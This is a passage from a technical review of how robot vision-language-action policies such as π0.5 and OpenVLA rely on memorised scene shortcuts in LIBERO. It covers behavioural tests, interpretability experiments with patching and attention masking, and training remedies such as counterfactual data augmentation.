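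Distance is probably only part of the problem in a swap. In a similar test on Object, π0.5 reached the alphabet soup in nine of ten episodes when the soup stood about 17 cm from its training place. After a swap that moved the soup 18 cm, π0.5 reached it only 42% of the time. A swap also puts another object in the soup's old place, and the arm may go to it instead. The comparison is loose because the two moves may be in different directions.

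OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA hardly adjusted when the objects moved. Either replaying fixed coordinates or returning to a remembered place could produce these results. The smallest move was about 13 cm, so the test did not measure whether the models can correct for a few centimetres.

After an object moves, a model sometimes finds it but fails to grasp or carry it in the unfamiliar position. π0.5 reached every Goal target that had moved less than 20 cm but completed the task in only 47.5% of those episodes. On Object, when the milk carton stood 13 cm from its training position, π0.5 reached it in all ten episodes but never got it into the basket.

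### What 381 failed and successful rollouts looked like

To see what a policy does over a whole rollout, Chen, Hou and colleagues had a person watch 381 videos of π0.5 under deliberate changes to the instruction or the scene. The annotator compared each video with the original task, the changed task and the other tasks in the demonstrations, then chose one of seven labels. Four labels cover rollouts that followed the original task or the changed task, either clearly or approximately. The other three cover rollouts that followed a different demonstrated task, mixed tasks together, or collapsed with no coherent motion.

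The table merges the clear and approximate labels. The researchers changed the scene without changing the instruction only in the Object rows. When they reworded a location in Spatial, they also moved the bowl to match.

| Suite and change | Rollouts | Original task | Another trained task | Mixture | Changed task | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: new verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
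| Goal: new object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Goal: new destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Goal: several of these together | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Goal: instruction cut short | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long: one of two objects replaced | 30 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Long: new destination | 30 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long: another task's instruction | 12 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Object: positions swapped | 30 | 25 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
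| Object: target shifted 10 cm | 30 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| Object: swapped and shifted | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial: new object | 30 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Spatial: reworded location | 60 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 5 |
| Spatial: new destination | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 381 | 200 | 59 | 5 | 101 | 16 |

In all, 69% of the rollouts followed a familiar behaviour (the original task, another trained task or a mixture), 27% followed the changed requirement, and 4% collapsed. A policy with poor or erratic control would collapse much more often.

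The 69% share of familiar behaviour depends on how many rollouts of each kind the researchers ran, so it is not an estimate of how often π0.5 would behave this way in use. In two of the tests, the 10 cm shift and the reworded locations, a familiar behaviour can still be correct. Without those two tests, the share is 87% of 291 rollouts.

On Goal, the policy carried out a different trained task in 44 of 120 rollouts. It did this in 21 of 30 rollouts when the new instruction changed several parts at once. A policy that ignored its instruction would not switch tasks when the wording changed, so the instruction must have influenced the choice. When the instruction gave a new destination in Spatial and Long, the arm stayed with the original task in 59 of 60 rollouts. The Spatial and Long results fit a scene shortcut, but they also fit a policy that matches each new instruction to the nearest trained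 one.

Such labels involve judgement, so a second person independently labelled 117 of the videos. The two annotators agreed on 73.5% of them when using all seven labels. They agreed on 90.6% when judging only whether the arm followed a familiar behaviour, with κ = 0.78. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. The broad finding is therefore fairly reliable, but the exact division between the finer labels is less so.

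Chen, Hou and colleagues also used software to check some of the labels. For each of 99 Goal rollouts that the annotator had labelled as the original task or another trained one, they searched for the human demonstration with the most similar path, allowing for differences in speed. In 87 of the 99, that demonstration belonged to the task the annotator had named. A second measure, using only the paths of the hand and gripper, agreed in 83. These results support the task labels, but they can't show how exactly the arm copied a demonstration, because some demonstration will always be the nearest, even if the arm's path is unlike all of them.

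GR00T N1.7 behaved similarly on the same 381 tests. It followed a familiar behaviour in 73% of rollouts, followed the changed requirement in 14%, and collapsed in 13%, mostly on Goal. GR00T has a different action network from π0.5, so the pattern is not limited to one design.

The five mixtures all came from Long, where each task has more than one part. In one, the new instruction named a combination of two objects that no demonstration contained. The arm completed a segment from one trained task and then began a segment from another. Five examples are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that the arm can join pieces of different demonstrations instead of replaying a single one from start to finish.

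### Ten centimetres to the side

The three Object tests in the table show how closely π0.5's behaviour matches exact replay. When the named object swapped places with another, π0.5 usually took whatever was in the named object's old position (25 of 30 rollouts), but when the named object moved only 10 cm, the arm usually went to its new position (25 of 30).

Chen, Hou and colleagues then combined the two changes. They swapped the named object with another and placed that other object 10 cm from the named object's original position. In all nine rollouts, the arm went to the wrong object at its shifted position and picked it up.

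The model must have used the camera images to guide the hand to the object, because an arm repeating fixed coordinates would have closed its gripper on empty space. A 10 cm shift is also far larger than the variation Allada and colleagues measured in the Object targets' starting positions.

The named object was also on the table, but the arm followed a different object near the memorized location. This is retrieval with tracking, in which the policy retrieves a rough destination from memory and then uses the cameras to guide the hand to something nearby, whether or not the instruction names it. It would also explain a rollout described in *LIBERO-PRO*, in which the gripper closed on empty air after the experimenters removed the salad dressing. With nothing near the memorized location to follow, the arm may have just finished the familiar motion.

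The nine rollouts are enough to reject fixed-coordinate replay for π0.5 in this situation, and the distance tests suggest that its tracking extends to roughly 20 cm. But nine rollouts of one policy, all with the same size of shift, are limited evidence for a general account.

### An older policy that chose between two places

In *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found something much closer to literal replay in the original OpenVLA. They tested the version fine-tuned on Object by putting each task's target in all six places that objects normally occupy in the suite, first with the other five objects present and then alone. They also tried the target alone in four new places. They ran ten trials each time.

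OpenVLA succeeded only when the target was in one of the suite's two training positions, and even then in no more than half the trials. Removing the other objects made almost no difference. According to Pang and colleagues, the arm headed straight for one of the two positions, apparently at random, and carried out a fixed grasp without searching or correcting, so the gripper closed on nothing if the object was elsewhere.

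OpenVLA seems much less flexible than π0.5 here. The centre of one new place is only about 7 cm from that of a training place, according to the coordinates Pang and colleagues list, and OpenVLA never succeeded there either.

OpenVLA can't normally be choosing at random, though. The study includes the ordinary arrangement, with the target at its own training place and the other objects where they usually stand. Choosing at random between two places would limit success there to about 50%, yet OpenVLA succeeded 87.3% of the time on ordinary Object tasks when Moskalenko and colleagues tested it. Something in the newer study must have disrupted its choice.

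A likely cause is the way each trial began. Pang and colleagues reset the simulator instead of loading the benchmark's saved starting states, because those states fix the layout. The reset slightly changed the positions of the objects, the basket and the hand in the image. If OpenVLA identifies the task from the exact appearance of the scene, these changes may have prevented it from identifying which of the two places was correct. The study would then show how the policy behaves when it no longer recognises the scene.

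It is also unclear whether the arm used camera input once it had chosen which place to reach for. Pang and colleagues show images of the behaviour from two tasks but don't measure the arm's paths. After a reset, the target can start anywhere in a 5 cm square. Allada and colleagues' camera-free controller succeeded only a third of the time across a square of that size, so a similar controller that also had to guess between two places would succeed about one time in six. OpenVLA's best scores reached 50%, so it may have made small corrections near the object. But each score came from only ten trials, so the best of many could partly reflect luck.

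### Diffusion policies as lookup tables

The most direct argument for literal memorisation comes from research on Diffusion Policy, a close relative of flow matching. These policies receive no instruction and usually learn one task from scratch. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such a policy works like a lookup table, finding the training image most similar to the current camera image and outputting the actions recorded with it.

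They trained a physical arm to grasp a cup, with one demonstration at each of 30 positions. Then they put the cup between those positions, moved it into areas without demonstrations, and added distracting images. They scored each output by how closely it matched a recorded sequence:

similarity = 1 − (distance to the nearest recorded sequence) / (distance between the two nearest recorded sequences)

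If the two nearest recorded sequences are 10 cm apart on average, a new path halfway between them is 5 cm from each and scores 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. An exact copy of either scores 1. A high score means only that the policy recalled the movement, not that the movement was useful.

The scores stayed close to 1 even with distracting objects in view. When the cup stood between training positions, the policy closely reproduced one of the four neighbouring demonstrations instead of producing a path between them. When the input was a picture of a cat or a dog, it still output a recorded grasp, usually the same one or two.

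He and colleagues then built an actual lookup table, which matched the diffusion policy's performance on relatively small datasets with about 0.3% of the computing time. This shows that recall is enough for such tasks, and the similarity scores are evidence that the diffusion policy relies on it.

VLAs may behave similarly, because they have far more parameters than a typical diffusion policy and developers fine-tune them on about 50 demonstrations per task. In a toy experiment, He and colleagues trained a large network on 20 points from the outline of a star, and it could reproduce only those points. When they gave it 100,000 points, it learned the whole outline. A VLA's fine-tuning dataset is small, like the set of 20 points, but its earlier robot training used far more data. He and colleagues accept that larger datasets may bring real generalisation, though in 2025 they thought this was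 beyond the state of the art.

π0.5 followed objects moved 10 cm from their training positions, and often farther, which doesn't fit the idea that it looks up complete recorded grasps. The cup-grasping policy instead replayed a neighbouring demonstration.

A lookup table of shorter motions is harder to rule out. Actions in LIBERO are small shifts of the hand, and π0.5 chooses a new chunk of actions after every five it executes. It could use the latest camera image to select each piece, joining recorded shifts in a new order and bringing the hand to a spot that no demonstration reached. Similarly, He and colleagues note that their own table can react to changes because it uses new images to look up each new sequence.

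The 10 cm tests therefore rule out replay of a whole path, but not recall of short fragments. Researchers would need to score each of a VLA's action chunks against the nearest recorded chunks, as He and colleagues did for the cup, to tell recalled fragments from newly computed movements. The path comparison by Chen, Hou and colleagues can't make this distinction, because it identifies the nearest whole demonstration without measuring how much closer it is than the next one.

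## What happens inside the network

When an arm goes to an object's old position, its movements don't show whether the policy has lost track of the object or has located it and sent the arm elsewhere anyway. Several teams have looked inside the networks to find out. In π0.5, the instruction influences the arm by two routes. After an object moves, one steers the arm toward the object and the other toward its old position.

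### Readouts, patching and masking

A VLA splits each camera image into a grid of patches and the instruction into words or parts of words, then turns each piece into a token. Every token carries a long list of numbers, its activations, which the network updates layer by layer. Within each layer, a step called attention moves information between tokens. Each token assigns a weight to every token it has access to, then adds a weighted mix of their contents to its own. Researchers say that a token "reads" the tokens it takes information from.

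In π0.5, the image and instruction tokens form a prefix in which every token can attend to every other. The action expert has its own tokens, which attend to the prefix while the expert turns noise into an action chunk.

Researchers study these activations in three ways. A *readout* involves recording activations and checking what information they contain, often by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something such as the object in the instruction. *Activation patching* involves overwriting some activations in one run with activations from another and checking whether the movement changes. *Masking*, or attention knockout, involves setting the attention weights between two groups of tokens to zero so that one group can no longer attend to the other.

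Only patching and masking test causes, because they change something in the network and measure the effect. A probe can recover information that does not influence the arm. Jiang and colleagues trained probes on the instruction tokens of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, even though both policies usually went for the scene's original item. This is not surprising, since the instruction contains the object's name. The result shows that fine-tuning did not erase the name, but it does not explain why the name has so little effect.

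Srivastava and Aqlan found a similar gap when they gave OpenVLA prohibitions. The negation was present in the activations, but it did not suppress the forbidden task. At layer 4 of 32, a probe always distinguished "not" from a neutral insertion of the same length, and at layer 28 its balanced accuracy was still 0.76. Another probe, which predicted the task the robot would carry out, gave the named task a probability of at least 0.73 through layer 28, with or without "not" before it.

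Readouts can also show what training changes. Jiang and colleagues found that before π0.5 was fine-tuned on LIBERO, its activations for instructions naming the same object clustered together across scenes. After fine-tuning, its middle-layer activations clustered mainly by scene. This is consistent with the model using the scene as a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the change in clustering caused the shortcut.

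### A readout of the wrong task

On Goal, changing the instruction often makes π0.5 perform a different trained task. Chen, Hou and colleagues asked whether, in these cases, the prefix already resembles the prefix for the task that π0.5 performs.

They took 45 such rollouts and computed the prefix for each changed instruction. They then computed prefixes for the same camera image paired with each of the ten trained instructions. They ranked these ten by how closely their final-layer contents, which the action tokens read, matched those of the changed instruction. The task the arm had performed ranked first in 34 of the 45 cases and in the top three in 43. Ranking by shared words alone, with more weight on rare ones, put it first in 22 cases, and guessing would put it first in four or five.

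The image was the same in every comparison, so the differences between the ten prefixes came from the instructions. The result supports the lookup account and suggests that the network matches instructions by more than shared words. However, the researchers chose these rollouts because the arm had switched tasks, so the readout doesn't cover the many rollouts in which the arm kept to the original task.

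### Replacing what the action network reads

Chen, Hou and colleagues used pairs of Object tasks to test whether the prefix controls where the arm goes. In each pair, the first task's scene also contained the target of the second, called the donor task. The arm started in the first task's scene with that task's usual instruction. At every policy call, the researchers replaced the prefix with one computed from the donor task's opening image and instruction. They ran each of the 50 possible pairs four times.

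The arm ended nearer the donor task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, but in none of the 200 control rollouts with the scene's own prefix. The replacement also stopped the arm from completing the scene's usual task, which it completed in every control, but the arm never completed the donor task either. In GR00T N1.7, the researchers replaced the features that the action network reads. The arm then ended nearer the donor task's object in 121 of 200 rollouts, but again never completed the donor task.

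The lack of completed tasks is unsurprising because the donor prefix came from an image of another scene and never updated, so the action network had no live view of the objects. The prefix also combined an image with an instruction, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

A smaller test did separate them by keeping the camera image the same and replacing only the final-layer prefix with that of another Goal instruction, for a single call of the policy. The predicted movement shifted more toward the human demonstrations of the substituted task than toward those of other tasks (average cosine 0.44 against 0.18, where 1 means the same direction). Changing the instruction's effect on the prefix therefore changes the movement, at least over one action chunk.

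In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced activations much closer to the output. They recorded the action-token activations in the last two layers of π0.5's action expert during a successful rollout. They then wrote these activations, step by step, into a rollout of a different task in a different scene. By their measure, the arm's movement followed the recorded task 99.6% of the time. They concluded that the policy stores movements as programs tied to fixed coordinates.

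This evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests. Overwriting every action token just before the output is close to replaying the recorded commands, so even a policy that had used vision to find the object would probably repeat its old path. The conclusion also fits poorly with the 10 cm tests, in which π0.5 followed displaced objects.

Another experiment by Grant and colleagues gives better evidence of where the network chooses its task. They removed the instruction and edited the vision-language model's activations only at the positions where the instruction would have been. This restored the choice of task in four of five VLAs, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert.

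### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

Zhang and colleagues used masking to find out why π0.5 sometimes reaches a moved object but usually returns to its old place. The instruction can affect π0.5's action tokens in two ways:

1. On the image route, image tokens read the instruction, and the action tokens then read those image tokens. The patches that show the requested object can come to differ from the rest of the image, so this route could support grounding.
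2. On the direct route, the action tokens read the instruction tokens themselves.

The researchers blocked each route in every layer and at every step of action generation, leaving the image and instruction unchanged. They also checked the masks. Reordering the instruction's words no longer changed the image tokens when the image route was blocked, and altering the information available to the action tokens from the instruction tokens no longer affected the action chunk when the direct route was blocked.

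They then ran five Object tasks with the objects' positions swapped. The table shows how many times the gripper first closed at each place, out of 200 episodes per condition. The first column again leaves out reaches in the two tasks where the swap put the requested object at the suite's other training place. The last column includes all five tasks.

| π0.5 after a position swap | Reached moved object | Closed at old place | Completed task |
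|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route blocked | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both blocked | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Blocking the image route eliminated the reaches, so π0.5 needs that route to find a moved object. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the reaches and roughly halved the returns to the old place. π0.5 therefore already uses some grounding, but the direct route often overrides it. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave the same pattern, with reaches falling from 35 to 0 or rising to 71. (The researchers went on to build a guidance method from these two effects.)

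In familiar scenes, blocking the direct route barely affected π0.5. It still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes and completed the task in 196, the same number as with nothing blocked. In the 250-episode repeat, it reached the object in 249 episodes with the direct route blocked and 213 with the image route blocked. Either route is usually enough when the object is where it was in the demonstrations, so ordinary tests don't reveal the conflict.

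Even with the direct route blocked, the arm reached the moved object in only about a third of episodes. Something else must therefore also steer it to the object's old position, perhaps the image tokens, which also carry information about the scene and the instruction.

Zhang and colleagues also blocked attention to only the tokens of the object's name. When image tokens couldn't attend to the name, reaches again fell to zero. When action tokens couldn't attend to it, reaches barely changed, from 29 to 30, probably because the other instruction tokens had already attended to the name and passed on its effects.

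To test what the direct route carries, the researchers gave the action tokens and image tokens different instructions. In the orange-juice task, when the image tokens received the normal instruction and the action tokens received one for a second object, the gripper closed at the second object's training position in 16 of 50 episodes. With the same image-token instruction, it never closed there when the action tokens received the normal instruction or none. When the image tokens received no instruction, the gripper closed there in all 50 episodes if the action tokens received the second object's instruction, and in 30 if they received none.

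In the alphabet-soup task, by contrast, the second instruction only weakened the pull toward the soup's old location, as blocking the direct route did. It did not draw the arm to where its own object had been in training. So the direct route can carry a remembered location, but the strength of that memory varies between instructions.

### Whether the name still finds the object

The image route can help only if the network connects the name with the right part of the picture. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention the name's tokens gave to each image patch before and after an object moved. In π0.5, the share of the name's attention on a wine bottle's new position rose from 0% before the move to 30% after it. In π0, attention did not follow the bottle.

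Across nine moved objects, the tokens for an object's name in π0.5 attended to the image patches showing that object 6.4 times as much as to an average patch. The ratio fell to 1.3 when the instruction named a different object, so the patches did not attract attention merely because they were easy to notice. In π0, π0-FAST, SmolVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, the ratio was only 0.8 to 1.5 when the instruction named the correct object.

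The difference between π0.5 and π0 existed before LIBERO fine-tuning. Both policies start from PaliGemma, where the attention for an object's name follows the object when it is moved. Before any LIBERO training, the π0.5 base policy still had this ability, but the π0 and π0-FAST base policies had lost it. Something in their earlier robot training must have caused the loss, though the comparison doesn't identify what.

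Attention weights don't prove that the network uses what it attends to, but two other results support a real difference between π0.5 and π0. Changing only the object's name altered π0.5's image tokens roughly 1.6 to 1.9 times as much at the named objects as elsewhere, while in π0 it altered them less there than elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also removed the competing influence in π0 by blocking the direct route, but without a working link from name to object, the gripper still closed at the old place in 198 of 200 episodes.

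Blocking the image route in π0 made the gripper close at the suite's other training place in 72 of 200 episodes, up from none. The route apparently helps select which memorized place the arm goes to, so it isn't always used for grounding.

π0.5's name attention also varies between objects. It singles out the alphabet soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice, but not the BBQ sauce. This may explain a conflicting example from Jiang and colleagues. When they changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, the name's attention in π0.5 stayed on the tomato sauce. Their example may show a weakness with one object rather than a general failure.

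The name tokens' attention through the main camera stays on an object even when the gripper is far away, but the action tokens' attention to the object falls with distance, especially through the wrist camera. This fits the researchers' suggestion that what the cameras show near the hand refines a movement but doesn't redirect it.

### From a name to a location

In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026) used patching to trace how a VLA turns an object's name into a location to reach for. They studied three VLAs, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, in scenes with one object on the left and one on the right.

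Suppose the apple is on the left and the instruction asks for it. The researchers copied activations from a donor run into a run like this. They varied the donor run in three ways to find out what information the copied activations contained. The table shows whether each kind of information should send the arm to the banana on the right.

| What the activations carry | Donor: banana requested, positions swapped | Donor: banana requested, same positions | Donor: apple requested, positions swapped |
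|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the scene | Goes right | Stays left | Goes right |
| Identity of the object | Goes right | Goes right | Stays left |
| Location of the target | Stays left | Goes right | Goes right |

For instance, if the banana is requested and the positions are swapped, the donor's target is also on the left. Copying the target's location should change nothing, but copying the identity "banana" should send the arm to the right, where the banana is in the current scene.

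They scored each patch by how far it moved the arm's predicted path toward the path for the other object:

E = (patched path − original path) · (other path − original path) / ‖other path − original path‖²

E is 0 if the patch doesn't shift the path toward the other path, and 1 if the switch is complete. If the other path ends 20 cm to the right and the patch shifts the whole path halfway there, E is 0.5.

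In the early layers, image tokens carried the layout and the noun's tokens carried the object's identity. In deeper layers, the target's location appeared in the text tokens. In π0.5 it also appeared in the image tokens, which fits the image route that Zhang and colleagues identified.

The action expert took most of this information from a narrow band of one to three layers. In π0.5, patching what the expert read from a single layer produced a shift of more than 35%, and patching three adjacent layers produced one of more than 70%. Swann and colleagues checked this with full simulated tasks in MolmoBot. A version whose action expert could read only three of 36 layers succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 episodes, compared with 46.9% for the original. When they adapted the original to use a single layer, its success rate was 44.5% with layer 24, which is in the important band, and 17.8% with layer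 12.

These results complicate the idea that the direct route carries only memories. Swann and colleagues found that the text tokens of π0.5 contained the target's location in the current scene, because they had also attended to the image. Zhang and colleagues found that blocking the action tokens from attending to the text improved reaching after a swap. One possible explanation is fine-tuning on LIBERO, where storing a remembered location in the text tokens works as well as storing the current one. The patching experiments also covered only the first moment of an episode, with 13 pairs of objects and two possible positions.

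### Routes in different architectures

In OpenVLA, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, image tokens come before the instruction and can attend only to earlier tokens. They can't attend to the object's name, so these models lack the image route found in π0.5. Instead, text tokens have to combine the name with the picture.

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared π0.5 with OpenVLA by blocking different connections. Each score comes from 200 episodes. In the table, "exchange" means attention between image tokens and text tokens in either direction.

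| Policy and blocked connection | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, nothing blocked | 96.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| π0.5, image–text exchange | 11.5% | 71.5% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, actions reading text | 96.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 39.0% |
| π0.5, image–text exchange and actions reading text | 10.5% | 46.0% | 70.5% | 71.5% |
| π0.5, actions reading images | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
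| OpenVLA, nothing blocked | 74.5% | 74.0% | 75.5% | 58.0% |
| OpenVLA, image–text exchange | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, actions reading text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, actions reading images | 16.0% | 32.5% | 44.0% | 1.0% |

The Goal column is the most useful for π0.5, because the scene does not identify the task there. Blocking the action tokens from reading the text made no difference, but blocking the exchange reduced success to about one in ten, as if the policy had received no instruction. The instruction must therefore select the task mainly through image tokens that have read it. Zhang and colleagues likewise report that the direct route from text to actions is almost unnecessary in familiar scenes. However, a working image route does not prove grounding, since the image tokens could simply carry a label for one of the ten tasks.

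OpenVLA, by contrast, fails completely when its action tokens can't attend to the text, but still succeeds sometimes when they can't attend to the images, presumably because the text tokens already contain the image information it needs. Shi and colleagues also found that π0.5 depends on images mainly in a few layers, much like the narrow band that Swann and colleagues found, while OpenVLA's dependence is spread across more layers.

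Srivastava and Aqlan located more precisely where the task is represented within OpenVLA's text tokens. They kept the camera frame fixed, replaced activations from one Goal instruction with those from another, and measured how much of the change in the first action token each replacement reproduced, with 1 meaning all of it.

| Tokens replaced | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | From layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
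| Instruction words that differ | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.04 | – | 0.77 |

Before layer 12 of OpenVLA, the choice of task depends mostly on the instruction tokens. From layer 16 onward, it depends mostly on the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces the first action token.

Whether researchers can change the robot's task depends on where in the network they intervene. Adding a fixed set of numbers to the instruction tokens at layer 8 made the robot perform the other task in 12 of 18 rollouts. Replacing the last prompt token's activations at layer 16 did so in none of 18. That replacement changed the first number of the movement but had almost no effect on the next five, because the later action tokens could still attend to the original instruction. When Srivastava and Aqlan also replaced the activations of every action token, they redirected 7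 of 18 rollouts at layer 16 and 15 of 18 at layer 24.

So the last prompt token holds the goal only for the start of each movement. The numbers of rollouts are also small, and a result of 0 in 18 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%. (The researchers also tested readouts of the goal as a way to monitor the robot.)

### Visual cues in the early layers

The experiments so far mostly trace the effect of language. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of a misleading visual cue. Like Xing and colleagues, they trained policies on Spatial tasks with different camera viewpoints and then swapped the viewpoints. They used two tasks, each with its own viewpoint.

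They measured the conflict from the action tokens' final-layer activations. For each of the two training combinations, they averaged the activations to get a reference point. In a swapped case, one reference matches the instruction and the other matches the viewpoint:

action margin = (distance to instruction's reference − distance to viewpoint's reference) / distance between references

A positive margin means the activations are closer to those of the task the viewpoint suggests. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, the margin rose with the rate of shortcut behaviour in rollouts (Kendall's τ = 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

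Gerigk and colleagues then blocked the action tokens from reading images, language, the robot's state or one another, one layer at a time. In all three models they plotted, image information pushed the activations toward the viewpoint's task in the early layers, and language could push them back in later layers. This correction was strongest in SmolVLA and weak or reversed in models prone to the shortcut. The result led the researchers to develop a training method called task scrubbing.

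The choice of vision-language model mattered even when the training data stayed the same. SmolVLA showed no shortcut behaviour in these tests, unlike π0 and π0.5, but a version of SmolVLA built on PaliGemma was highly susceptible. This is almost the reverse of the result on Object, where SmolVLA mostly followed the scene and π0 followed the instruction to a remembered place. The two results involve different cues, a camera viewpoint and an arrangement of groceries, and Gerigk and colleagues trained on only two tasks. A policy's tendency to follow the scene evidently depends on the cue and the training set as well as on its architecture.

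### What masking can distort

Masking gives later layers combinations of activations that never occurred in training. A policy may fail because it has lost necessary information or because the unfamiliar activations disrupt it. One result in VLA-Trace points to disruption. On Long, π0.5 scored 0% when the image and text tokens couldn't attend to each other. But when Shi and colleagues also stopped the action tokens from attending to the text, success rose to 71.5%. Removing more information should not help unless the isolated text tokens were disrupting the action expert. The 0% therefore doesn't measure how much π0.5 needs language on Long.

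The routes are also not fully separate. Instruction tokens in π0.5 attend to the image, so blocking the direct route also removes some visual information. Image tokens attend to the whole instruction and may carry a memorized location. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

However, disruption is a poor explanation for their main result. Blocking the direct route raised the number of completed tasks after a swap from 15 to 81, and damage alone would not make a policy more than five times as successful. Disruption might explain some of the reaches lost when they blocked the image route. But with the same mask, π0.5 still reached the object in 213 of 250 familiar episodes, so the arm still worked well when the object was in its usual place.

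## Remedies, and what they show about the cause

If policies take shortcuts because their demonstrations allow it, new demonstrations that rule out the shortcut should help more than extra copies of the old ones. If the instruction has too little influence on the arm, strengthening that influence should be enough. Researchers have tried both remedies, mostly on π0.5 in LIBERO. A remedy can work for reasons its designers did not intend, so results are most useful when an explanation also predicts which cases will not improve.

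### Adding scenes that need a different motion

Chen, Hou and colleagues designed Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT) to supply the conditional action support that LIBERO's demonstrations lack. Their software takes a demonstration, mirrors or shifts the table layout, and transforms the hand's path to match. A controller then carries out the new path in the new scene, and the software keeps the recording only if the task succeeds. Each demonstration (s, ℓ, a) gains a counterpart (s′, ℓ, a′) with the same instruction but a different scene and motion.

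The ECT loss also puts both halves of a pair into the same training update and adds their ordinary imitation losses:

L = average over pairs of [ L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′) ]

The main comparison used π0.5 with its language model frozen. All versions had the same number of training steps and examples per update, and each score below is the average of three training runs.

| Suite | Familiar tasks, full ECT | Swap, standard | Swap, ECT data | Swap, ECT data and loss | Changed task, standard | Changed task, ECT data and loss |
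|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4% | 52.7% | 72.1% | 74.4% | 22.3% | 22.1% |
| Object | 99.1% | 38.3% | 71.1% | 70.8% | 23.0% | 31.3% |
| Goal | 95.6% | 41.3% | 51.8% | 55.5% | 20.6% | 35.7% |
| Long | 92.8% | 12.7% | 29.5% | 34.7% | 19.5% | 22.5% |
| Average | 96.5% | 36.3% | 56.1% | 58.9% | 21.4% | 27.9% |

Average success after a position swap rose from 36% to 59%, and the new data account for about 20 of the 23 percentage points. Quadrupling the number of original demonstrations had barely changed these scores, so the new motions matter more than the number of demonstrations. The policy still scores 38 points lower on swaps than on familiar tasks, and 69 points lower on changed tasks.

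The improvement would mean less if the mirrored scenes happened to reproduce the test scenes, so the researchers compared each swapped test layout with the nearest mirrored layout for the same task. The positions of objects and fixtures differed by an average of at least 6.4 cm in every comparison. In every suite, the typical test layout was farther from the mirrored layouts than from the original ones.

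GR00T N1.7 gained less. Trained on the ECT data from all four suites with the standard loss, it averaged 20% on swaps, compared with 1% for the official checkpoints, but this was still 73 points below its success rate on familiar tasks. Part of the gain may come from the broader training, since the official checkpoints were each trained on a single suite.

### The scene has to reveal the answer

On Object, an early version of ECT mirrored each scene from front to back, and success on familiar tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The mirroring changed the required motion but left the most prominent objects in similar parts of the image. Success was 93% with a left-right mirror and 97% with a front-back mirror followed by a shift.

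Chen, Hou and colleagues argue that the mirrored pair removed the instruction as a guide without providing a usable visual cue in its place. If a network can't tell two scenes apart, and the same instruction requires a different motion in each, it can only guess which of the two motions is correct. That can't be the whole explanation, because a policy that guessed would still succeed about half the time.

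These early runs also show that recognisable scenes are not enough. The versions that preserved performance in familiar settings raised swap success on Object from zero to only between 1% and 8%. The 71% in the table came later, from training on all four suites with a different fine-tuning recipe.

### What the added data left out

Chen, Hou and colleagues repeated their 381 behavioural tests on a policy trained with full ECT. The share of rollouts that followed the changed requirement rose from 27% to 48%, and the share that followed a familiar behaviour fell from 69% to 47%. (The comparison was with the official π0.5, whose language model was not frozen, so ECT was not the only difference.)

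The improvement was limited to destinations. When a Spatial instruction named a new destination, the official policy completed the original placement in 29 of 30 rollouts and the ECT policy in only 3. Both policies still picked up the bowl when the instruction named a new object. The ECT data vary where destinations are, but every Spatial instruction still names the same black bowl, so the policy never needs to use the object's name in that suite. These results strongly support the data explanation, because it accounts for both the improvement with new destinations and the failure with new objects.

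Filling that gap requires the opposite kind of data, with several requests for the same scene. Chen, Hou and colleagues describe CAST, a 2025 method by Catherine Glossop and colleagues, as keeping the observation fixed while changing both the instruction and the action. In the soup-and-butter example, ECT would add "soup" in the scene where the two have swapped places, and CAST would add "butter" in the original scene. Demonstrations of the 59 extra tasks in LangGap would serve the same purpose as CAST, since each task keeps a LIBERO layout and changes the request. The crossed dataset, which neither shortcut fits, needs both kinds of addition, because with only one kind, a single input is still enough to determine the action in part of the data.

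Chen, Hou and colleagues also tried the ECT loss on CALVIN, whose training scenes already require different motions for the same instruction. Without added data, the loss raised the share of test sequences in which π0.5 completed five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%. Adding mirrored scenes as well gave 71%, possibly because training covered only about a quarter of that larger dataset. Each figure comes from a single training run.

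### Practice on the same tasks

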